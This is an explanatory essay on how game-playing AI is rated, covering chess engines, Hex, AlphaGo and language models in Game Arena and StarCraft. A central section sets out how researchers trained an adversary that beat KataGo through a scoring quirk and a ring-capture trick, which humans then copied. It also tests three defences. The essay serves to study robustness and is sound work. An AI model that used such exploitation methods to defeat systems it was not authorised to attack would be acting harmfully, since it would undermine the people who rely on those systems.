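Measuring both gains in computing power avoids the problem of matching two lists. Stockfish 13 played evenly with Rebel while searching 20,000 positions a move to Rebel's 16 million, so the newer software was worth a factor of about 800. The newer hardware was worth a factor of 200. Counted in doublings, software contributed 56% of the total gain and hardware 44%. The same two programs therefore give quite different splits depending on the unit.

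The advantage of new software looks even larger among modern engines. Posters in *The future of computer chess*, a 2025 forum thread, discuss a match between a 2020 version of Stockfish and Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005 that was about a decade newer than Rebel. Fruit lost heavily despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time. *Useful data*, a copy of the Stockfish developers' measurements, shows the effect over a much shorter period. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in games of 10 seconds a side, and about 16 times as much in games of 60 seconds a side. Christiano expected this pattern if newer programs are better adapted to larger amounts of computing power.

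Software improvements can also come in one step. *Chessformer* (2026) replaced the neural network in the engine Leela Chess Zero with a new design of about the same size, and Leela gained more than 100 points at all three time limits tested. For comparison, the 14 months of work between Stockfish 16 and 17 had added about 46 points.

### Hex, where perfect play is known

Chess ratings have no natural zero or upper end, because nobody knows how a perfect player would play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this problem by studying Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect their own sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex has no draws, and on boards up to 9×9 a program called MoHex plays perfectly. Jones set MoHex's rating at zero, so every other rating showed how far a player was from perfect play.

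He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and snapshots trained on the same board size played 1,024 games against each other. At first, the networks played no better than at random, even with extra training. Ratings then climbed by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation before levelling off at zero.

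With the anchor, Jones could tell why the curve flattened. In chess, a flat curve might mean that a program is close to perfect, that its own weaknesses are limiting it, or that its progress is obscured by draws. In Hex, a curve that flattens at zero means that the program plays perfectly. The anchor also gave all the board sizes a common reference point, so Jones could compare them. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to the small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones, and the errors shrank quickly as he added more small boards to the fit.

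Jones noticed that a network with twice its opponent's training won about two-thirds of its games. The same result comes from a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. This is the Bradley–Terry model with computation as each player's strength, and it implies a gain of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation, fairly close to the 500 he measured. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

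He also varied how much the trained networks searched during play. On the 9×9 board, a network trained ten times as much could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. A rating is therefore weak evidence of how much a network has learned unless the amount of search is also reported.

The 500 points can't be compared directly with the 242 in chess, because they refer to computation during training, while the chess figure refers to computation during play. Hex also has no draws, which compress rating gaps in chess. Jones warned that the smooth curves might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules. The method also requires a perfect player, which no one has for chess.

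### Draws near the ceiling

Frequent draws keep top engines close together on the rating lists and can hide real differences in strength. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is plainly the better engine, but the result amounts to a rating gap of only 60 points. Without the draws, the gap would be 391 points. According to rebel13.nl's count of CCRL's faster games, engines rated above 2800 drew 44% of the time and engines above 3400 drew 67%. In five finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), played on very powerful computers, 89% of games were drawn.

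Testers get more decisive games by starting from positions that favour one side, and they have each engine play both sides. In 120,000 such games run by Pohl, White won 49.7%, Black won 0.8% and the rest were draws. The choice of openings can decide a match. In the 100-game final of the championship's nineteenth season, the score was still level at game 51, according to TCEC. Then the openings became more unbalanced, and Stockfish beat Leela by 18 wins to 9 because it was better at winning from good positions.

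The measurements in *Useful data* show how much openings and time limits change the apparent lead of Stockfish 17 over Stockfish 14.

| Time for each side | Lead from balanced openings | Lead from unbalanced openings | Extra time Stockfish 14 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 108 points | 165 points | 6 times |
| 60 seconds | 72 points | 164 points | 16 times |

When the games get longer, the newer version's lead shrinks by a third from balanced openings but stays the same from unbalanced ones. Yet the extra time the older version needs to match it nearly triples, so by that measure the lead grows. The developers prefer to score each pair of games from the same opening as one result. At 60 seconds, this gives leads of 205 and 221 points, so the choice of openings makes little difference.

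These choices also affect charts of engine progress. From Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 18, Computer Chess Index (2026) shows a gain of 521 points at its shortest time limit and 356 at its longest. Stockfish announced a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, while the index shows gains of 31, 10 and 27 points at its three time limits. Stockfish reported that version 19 gained up to 44 more points and won over three times as many game pairs as it lost.

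With weaker engines, the test setup can matter even more. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), one engine was rated about 300 points higher in one test than in another with a different time limit and reference opponent. Stockfish's built-in settings for weaker play were also unreliable anchors, with those labelled 2400 and 2600 only about 100 points apart.

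Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess ratings must stop at around 4000 because, if perfect play leads to a draw, a good enough engine can always draw and no opponent can outscore it. The argument for a ceiling is convincing if chess is a draw, which nobody has proved. The figure of 4000 is much weaker, since each rating list sets its own baseline and Stockfish 15.1 had passed 4000 on some of them. An earlier extrapolation, in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, estimated that the engine Komodo would always draw against itself at a rating of 3700 to 3800 on CCRL's scale. Stockfish has reached that range and is still improving, though slowly.

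### How the old forecasts did

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. They had no ratings to extrapolate and relied on a few early programs and a belief that machines would soon reason as people do. At the pace that Thompson and colleagues later measured, a program would take about 50 years to go from a beginner's rating of 800 to a champion's 2700.

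David Levy, an International Master, bet against such optimism in 1968, wagering that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He only had to judge that ten years was too soon for a machine to beat a player of his strength, not predict when one would. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7. *Chess and Informatics* notes that the program took one game, the first a computer had won against a master. Eleven years later, the computer Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0.

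Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolated the ratings themselves. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected a computer to beat the world champion by 1998, because machines were gaining about 45 points a year and the best humans were hardly improving. Deep Blue did so in 1997. His forecast was the most accurate of the forecasts, and his method was sound, but he was partly lucky to come so close, because the same method would have given 2006 with the Swedish list's ratings.

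The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computing power instead. He expected affordable computers to match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. His chart of chess ratings appeared in *Robot* in 1999, after Deep Blue's win, so it can't count as a successful forecast of that win. By Moravec's own estimate, Deep Blue won with only about a thirtieth of the brain's processing power, which shows a problem with using hardware as powerful as the brain as a milestone.

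The accuracy of a smaller forecast depends on its exact wording. In the forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, a poster named Kai estimated that doubling an engine's time was worth about 70 points and bet that it would be worth 45 by 2017. Stockfish 9, released in early 2018, gained between 45 and 52 points from a doubling when it had at least five minutes for 40 moves, but 109 points when it had 15 seconds. The prediction was therefore either very good or badly wrong, depending on which time control Kai meant.

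### Forty-nine years from beginner to superhuman

AI Impacts estimates that machines took about 49 years to cross the range of human chess ability, from a beginner's rating of around 800 in 1957 to Rybka's 2902 in 2006. They seem to have spent almost no time below that range, since the 1957 program, by Alex Bernstein, was the first that could play a complete game. Programs had improved for another 14 years when AI Impacts published its estimate in 2020, and they have kept improving since.

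The starting point is the weak part of the estimate, because the rating of 800 comes from Moravec's chart and AI Impacts could not find his source. Another unsourced chart, from 2002, shows a machine above 1000 in around 1950, before any complete chess program existed. Bernstein's program could easily have been a few hundred points weaker or stronger than 800. If it was at 500, and ratings rose steadily from there to 2902, machines would have reached 800 in about 1963 and taken 43 years to cross the human range. Ending at Deep Blue's victory instead of Rybka's rating would shorten the original estimate to 40 years. By any of these figures the crossing took decades, but the data are too poor to determine its length to within a few years.

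## Go programs and the opponents built to beat them

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19×19 grid, surround territory and capture each other's stones. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. According to Silver (2016), no program had beaten a professional without a handicap before. Within fifteen months, later versions had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 and won all 60 of their online games against top professionals. DeepMind also reported this progress as ratings. These came largely from games between versions of one program, whereas the chess lists pooled programs by many makers.

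### Where the rating of 5185 came from

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Its rating came from a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Player | Rating | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3055 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
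| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | – |

To set the level, they fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at values from an earlier tournament. They also added the results of the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, because without human results the ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those ten games connect the scale directly to people. By itself, AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win implies a rating 241 points above Lee Sedol's. If he had won one more game, the gap would have been 70 points.

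The ratings predict results between the programs. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master implies 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 in a separate match with two hours per side. The ratings are much weaker evidence about games against people. *truth from zero*, a blog post from December 2017, put AlphaGo Zero's rating over 1,500 points above the best humans. By the Elo formula, that means odds of more than 5,600 to 1 in its favor. Nobody could play enough games to check this, and the figure depends on the assumption that odds multiply at each step from Lee Sedol to AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

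Self-play can inflate a rating because small gains add up along a chain of versions. During training, a new version of AlphaGo Zero replaced the current best if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. A 55% score is worth 35 points, so a hundred such replacements would add 3,500 points, even if some of the gains came from habits that only worked against the previous version. The volunteer project Leela Zero had no anchor for its ratings, and its website listed the program at 15,000. In the forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?*, a player asks about this number, and another replies that it comes from self-play and guesses that the program is about as strong as AlphaGo Master.

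The table also shows how much a rating depends on the test setup. The same trained network was rated 2,130 points higher when it could search ahead.

DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's successors in a similar way. The first, AlphaZero, also played chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a tournament between AlphaZero versions from different stages of training, with one outside program per game as the anchor. The anchor in Go was AlphaGo Lee. For the next program, MuZero, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) used AlphaZero as the anchor in Go, which put one more program between the rating and any human. *Learning to Play* (2026) still reproduces AlphaZero's rating chart to show that AlphaZero was stronger than earlier programs. This use of the chart is sound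 because AlphaZero also beat those programs directly.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, a public Go program that David Wu released in 2019, also learned by self-play. Its strength depends on how much it searches before each move, which is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any human. With 512 visits, they estimated its rating at about 4500, over 600 points above the top human's.

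They then trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random play against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as its win rate rose. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

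The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won through a quirk of the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the adversary still had stray stones in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for that territory. A human opponent would have removed the stones, so one could fairly call this a technicality.

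Wang and colleagues therefore patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When the two versions of KataGo played each other without search, the patched one won 456 of 1,000 games, which makes it about 30 rating points weaker. The patch thus changed KataGo's rating only slightly but completely reversed its results against one opponent.

Training against the patched version produced a second adversary that doesn't rely on the passing trick. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary used 600 visits per move and beat the unpatched KataGo at every level of search.

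| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but it isn't a practical defence, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

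The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go. Tony Wang, a weak amateur who helped create it, beat it, and novices beat a copy of it on a public server. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows that Wang also beat the first adversary by more than 250 points on the board. These results form a non-transitive cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and amateurs beat the adversary.

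No single rating fits those results. A 97.3% score against KataGo puts the adversary 623 points above it. If KataGo is rated at least 4500, the adversary would be rated at least 5100, about 1,300 points above the best human. Its losses to amateurs would put it thousands of points lower. KataGo's own rating of 4500 has a related weakness because, as Wang and colleagues note, their method assumes transitivity at high levels of play. They estimated the rating through a chain of other programs, starting from one that had beaten four top professionals 20–0.

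People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used the method against several more programs.

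The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Wang argued in a forum discussion that even a 3.5% win rate is evidence of a flaw in ELF OpenGo, because the adversary loses to weak amateurs. A player who won that often against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3245, among the best 250 players in the world.

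### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

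*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the design behind modern language models, in case the original type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

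| Defence | Program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, a different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program, a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
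| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The exception, which scored the 91%, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing.

The defences helped. An adversary that won 81% of games when the program had 512 visits won only 4% when it had 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program to resist any one fixed attack took little computing power. But in each case a new adversary could find a variation that still worked, and the most successful ones at 512 visits needed no more than 6% as much computing power as the program they beat. Humans see little difference between the variations and can defend against all of them. The researchers ruled out the network type as the cause and suspect self-play, because a program that plays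 only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share.

### Cycles, uneven odds and copies

The same problem appears in a simpler case, a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, Elo gives the three players equal ratings and so predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every game. Every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, however many games they play.

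If ten identical copies of B replace the original and every pair still plays equally often, most of A's and C's games are against the copies. A does well in those games and C does badly, so the best-fitting ratings put A 109 points above the copies and the copies 109 points above C. The formula now gives A a 78% chance against C, although C still wins 70% of their games. A and C have moved from a three-way tie to the top and bottom of the list, even though nobody's play has changed.

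Copies also matter when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but the odds don't multiply as the formula requires. A 55% score is a gap of 35 points and a 52% score is a gap of 14, which together put A 49 points above C and predict that A beats C only 57% of the time.

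In a real pool, A and C also play each other, and those games widen the gap between their ratings. With one B and equal numbers of games for each pair, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, Lanctot and colleagues put the prediction at 63%. As more copies are added, the direct games between A and C have less effect on the ratings, and the prediction gets closer to 57%.

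When developers rate dozens of training versions of one program along with a single outside opponent, most of the results come from games between nearly identical versions. The outside opponent's results may then have little influence on how the versions rank.

Elo can get the order wrong even without copies or cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo*, by Bertrand and colleagues, considers a player who narrowly beats everyone. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against both players 2 and 3, while player 2 wins 95% of games against player 3. Player 1 scores 55% overall and player 2 scores 70%, so Elo ranks player 2 first, even though player 1 wins more often than not against both of the others. A player can earn a high rating by beating weak opponents very reliably as well as by beating strong ones, and the final list doesn't show which it did.

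### Cycles in human chess

Cycles also occur among people. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022) analysed more than a billion games from the chess sites Lichess and FICS. They counted three-way cycles and used a second measure from game theory. Both measures showed that cycles were most common in the middle of the rating range, roughly 1300 to 1700, and rarer among the weakest and strongest players.

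This fits a 2020 theory by Czarnecki and colleagues that compares games to a spinning top. There are few ways to play very badly, at the bottom, or very well, at the top, but many styles in between, each good against some opponents and poor against others. If so, a rating should be most trustworthy near the top, where AI developers usually quote it.

### What the alternatives give up

The disc rating that Bertrand and colleagues propose gives each player two numbers, u and v, and the logarithm of the odds that player i beats player j is u_i v_j − v_i u_j. If v is 1 for everyone, this is the Elo model. If the two numbers are treated as coordinates and the players in the 70% cycle are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.99, the model correctly predicts 70% for each pair. However, it no longer ranks the players, because no point on a circle is higher than another. One pair of numbers per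 player can also describe only a game that is entirely cyclic or one that has no cycles, so a mixture needs more pairs. An earlier multidimensional version of Elo, by Balduzzi and colleagues, can represent cycles too, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of a player can still distort it.

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, which scores each player against the mixture of opponents that is hardest to exploit. Adding copies of a player does not change the scores, because the copies share the weight that one of them would have had. But most opponents may get no weight at all, so the score can depend on a handful of them and change sharply when someone adds or removes a player.

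Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation as an election. Each game or task is a voter that ranks the players, and a voting rule combines the rankings. This avoids comparing scores from unrelated tasks, but it discards the size of each win within a task. Also, no rule that names a definite winner can guarantee both that a player who beats every other player head to head comes first, and that a player who comes first in two separate sets of results still comes first when they are combined.

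The method they favour, called maximal lotteries, satisfies both conditions and isn't affected by copies. It does this by returning probabilities when there is no clear winner. It would give the adversary, KataGo and an amateur a probability of about one third each. These probabilities describe the cycle fairly, but they don't produce a trend line that anyone could extrapolate.

### How much cycles matter at the top

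One could argue that this matters little among the best players. The human chess data support that view, as does the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, where the rating gap predicted the score to within two games in a hundred. Silver and colleagues also report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier work on self-play had suggested. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years, although many professionals used the program, and finding an opponent that could exploit it took a deliberate search with a great deal of computing power.

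In ordinary competition, a new Go program rated 300 points above an old one will probably beat the old one and do better against most other opponents. For charting progress over the years, cycles are a smaller problem than the choice of anchor.

But whether a pool has cycles depends partly on who is in it. Programs that learned by self-play, and people who studied with those programs, may share blind spots and never test them. The KataGo adversary shows that a cycle can include a program far stronger than any human. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post explaining the result, concludes that we should drop the word "superhuman". That goes too far if the word means beating people who play normally, which KataGo does easily, but it is fair if the word means that no human can reliably beat the program, since Pelrine did.

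A high rating therefore predicts well how a program will do against opponents like those it has already played, but not how badly it can do against one trained to beat it. Safety rules often depend on that worst case.

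## Language models rated as game players

AlphaGo and KataGo can only play Go. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mostly from text, but they can play a game if software describes the position to them and asks for a move. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, began rating them on its Game Arena platform. Game Arena opened with a knockout chess tournament between eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won. The Spectator called the play "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

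The knockout was an exhibition. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the rankings come from a separate contest in which every pair of models plays many games. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gave the first results as estimated human ratings, with o3 at 1686 and xAI's Grok 4, the runner-up, at 1395.

### Game Arena in November 2026

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game of deception played in conversation, because real decisions, unlike those in chess, are seldom made with complete information. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings at the time.

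Newer models have since passed them. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report 147,015 matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in ten games. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to each game and another to all ten games, weighted equally. The table shows the top five models overall and three others.

| Model | Chess | Poker | Dots and Boxes | All games |
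|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | – | 0 | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | – | 613 | 361 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | – | 907 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 439 | 716 | 313 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1245 | 412 | 488 | 284 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 375 | 579 | 248 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 417 | 436 | 222 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1343 | 0 | 411 | 201 |

The poker ratings date from early October and cover 28 models. They span 439 points, compared with 1,648 in chess, partly because luck narrows the gaps. Rating gaps also depend on match length. A Game Arena poker match lasts 100 hands, and only the overall winner counts. If the hands are independent, two models 439 points apart in 100-hand matches would be about 205 points apart in 25-hand matches.

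The overall rating does not show how much a model's performance varies between games. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of its nine games and second in two. In Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines on a grid and score by completing squares, it came last, although it generated more text per move than any other model. In an earlier release with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings of 247 and 243, but their results against each other differed widely by game. Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 games across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, lost all 8 of their chess games, and lost at poker by 118 matches to 82.

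Between that release and the November one, the ratings of 15 unchanged models moved by −27 to +19 points as new opponents joined. Kaggle retested eight others with an updated harness, the software that presents the game to a model and reads its answer, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 46 to 147. Most of that gain probably came from the harness, yet it is as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 5 on the November list.

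The choice of opponents also affects a model's rating. To save money, Kaggle schedules fewer matches between models once their order is clear. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back under a stricter version of this rule. The top three models' overall ratings fell by 61 to 71 points because a larger share of their matches was against close rivals. A single rating can't fit all ten games when the gaps between models differ from game to game, so it depends on which games and opponents supply most of the data.

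### Anchoring a chess rating

In each Game Arena game, the weakest model has a rating of zero, which in chess is Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Kaggle removed it, the next weakest model would be rated zero and every other chess rating would fall by about 50 points. No human or chess engine links the scale to other chess ratings, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 1648 doesn't mean it plays like a club player rated 1648.

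Games against engines of known strength can place language models on an existing rating scale. *LLM CHESS* (2025) first tested models against a player that moves at random, but the best models had a win/loss rate of at least 90%, and the random player's moves were too nonsensical to make it a realistic opponent. The paper therefore tested the stronger models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill. Dragon 1's five lowest levels have ratings from 250 to 750, and each of these models played at least 30 games at the lowest level. The results are only as accurate as the engine's ratings, and those given for weakened versions of Stockfish, another engine, have proved unreliable.

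A public leaderboard uses engines that have played thousands of games on Lichess to anchor language models' ratings to the site's scale. These engines include versions of Maia, a neural network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. The leaderboard also assigns a player that moves at random a rating of 400, the lowest Lichess allows. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the language models at 2243, which corresponds to a FIDE rating of roughly 2130. It has played only 13 games, and the 95% range for its leaderboard rating is 2038 to 2449.

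An anchor's name can mislead readers about its rating. Maia-1100, for example, is rated 1628 on this leaderboard. It finished ahead of every language model in *ChessArena* (2025), so a reader who took its name as its rating would conclude that all of them were rated below 1100.

Two chess rating lists can have different zero points and still agree, as long as the difference between a model's two ratings is about the same for every model.

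| Model | Game Arena chess | Lichess-anchored rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 2243 | +595 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1996 | +559 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 2178 | +863 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 1867 | +552 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1245 | 378 | −867 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 1587 | +453 |
| o3 | 931 | 1334 | +403 |

The Lichess-anchored figures are for high reasoning effort, except for Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) and o3 (default). Several have error margins of 100 to 250 points, which could explain some of the variation. GPT-5.5 is 314 points above o3 on one list and 956 below it on the other, a difference too large for these margins to explain. The lists use different harnesses, and GPT-5.5 evidently performs much better with one of them.

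### Illegal moves and forfeits

Unlike chess engines, language models sometimes make illegal moves, and each test has its own penalty for them. On the Lichess-anchored leaderboard, a model gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. Game Arena's software can prompt the model again a limited number of times, with or without an explanation of the mistake.

Even a small rate of illegal moves can make a model forfeit many games. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, illegal moves occur independently, and a second one forfeits the game. A model that makes 99.5% of its moves legally will forfeit about 2% of its games. The share rises to about a third at 97% and about nine in ten at 90%. GPT-5.5 at high effort makes 97.2% of its moves legally on the first attempt, which may help explain why its rating is no higher than the random mover's. The random mover never forfeits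 because it picks only from the legal moves.

Some testers show the model a list of the legal moves. ChessArena entered Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model trained for chess, both with and without the list.

| | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 5 | 28 |
| Illegal moves | 0.2% | 30.7% |
| Wins by checkmate | 7 | 0 |
| Wins by forfeit | 0 | 7 |

It won seven games with the list and seven without it, but none of the wins without it came by checkmate. The effect was smaller for Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance. In the standard format, the list raised its legal-move rate from 74% to 98% and moved it from sixth place to third, but the share of its moves that ChessArena counted as top moves stayed at 51%.

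*ChessBench* (2026), a summary that lists Claude.ai as its author, reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. It concludes that frontier models play badly because they fail to keep track of the board. That is probably part of the explanation, but Opus still failed 27% of the time when it only had to copy a move from the list, which doesn't require tracking the board. Formatting is another possible cause. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers were not valid chess notation, compared with less than 1% for every other model. The researchers counted these answers as illegal moves.

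Whether to show a model the list of legal moves depends on what the rating is for. A rating earned without the list reflects whether the model can play a whole game unaided, which is what people usually mean by playing chess. Showing the list makes the rating closer to a measure of how well the model chooses between moves, so ratings from the two setups shouldn't appear on the same trend line.

### Time to reason

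Most recent models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On the Lichess-anchored leaderboard, each setting has its own rating.

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1866 | 1755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 |

Gemini 3 Flash's rating rose by over 1,500 points between its minimal and medium reasoning settings, while the cost of a game rose from about 2 cents to $1.27. Part of the gain came from making fewer illegal moves, as its legal-move rate rose from 92% to 98%. More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 improved with a little reasoning but got no better with more, and Gemini 3 Flash's rating dropped from medium to high, though the drop is within the margin of error.

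A chart that shows each new model at its best setting combines gains from better training with gains from more computation per move. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" reported AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search, but language-model charts often leave out the setting.

### Programs that play StarCraft

A language model can also compete by writing a program that plays for it. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave ten models an hour each to write a C++ program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. The models could compile their code, play practice games and read summaries of them. When the hour ended, the harness took whatever code was there.

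Each model did this five times, producing 50 programs. Nine strong human-written programs and three simple demonstration programs brought the field to 62. Every entrant played every other entrant six times, twice on each of three maps, for 366 games per entrant and 11,346 in all. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games at once, so the order of play did not affect them, and then averaged the ratings of each model's five programs.

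A second step turns this average into a score. The Elo formula gives the expected result of a program with that rating against each of the twelve outside programs, and G is the average of those results. The score is

100 × (G of the model − G of the weakest) / (G of the strongest − G of the weakest)

where the weakest is a demonstration program called Four Gate Dragoon and the strongest is Stardust, the best human-written entrant. If their averages were 0.10 and 0.85, a model with an average of 0.40 would score 40. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for the highest score among the models. GPT-6 Sol came third, and the other seven were clearly behind.

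A later edition of StarSkirmish could include the same twelve outside programs and compare scores across editions, a means of comparison that Game Arena lacks. The programs anchor the scores less directly than it might seem, because about 80% of each model-written program's games are against other model-written programs, and those games affect its rating and therefore its score. The practice opponents also appear to be the same twelve programs that set the score, so a model can tune its code to beat them, much as chess programmers once tuned their opening books against commercial rivals.

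A fixed program plays these games, and the model makes no decisions once its hour is up. The rating therefore reflects how well the model can plan, write and debug code, and learn from practice games. It also reflects how fast the provider's servers run, because a faster model can fit more practice into its hour of real time. One serious bug can ruin all 366 games of a program, which is a good reason to have each model write five. But the average doesn't show how much the five differ. Five programs rated 1500 have the same average as one rated 2500 and four rated 1250, and a user who could test all five and keep the best would much prefer the second set.

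Other contests of this kind let models keep working on their code after play begins. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models revise their code between rounds, so the results also depend on how well a model adapts during the tournament. In LLM Skirmish, where models write scripts for another strategy game, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of 100 games and had a rating of 1778. An 85% score corresponds to a rating about 300 points above the average opponent's, which suggests that the scale is centred near 1500.

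### Chess engines and general ability

The best language models are still far weaker than chess engines. Chessdom gives 3000 as the minimum estimated rating for entry to the Top Chess Engine Championship, and Stockfish is near 3800 on CCRL's blitz list. Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated FIDE rating is about 2130. The rating scales aren't exactly comparable, but even an error of several hundred points would leave the engines well ahead. Engines and language models also work very differently. Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, while Gemini 4 Carbon generates about 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per chess move in Game Arena, which costs 16 cents.

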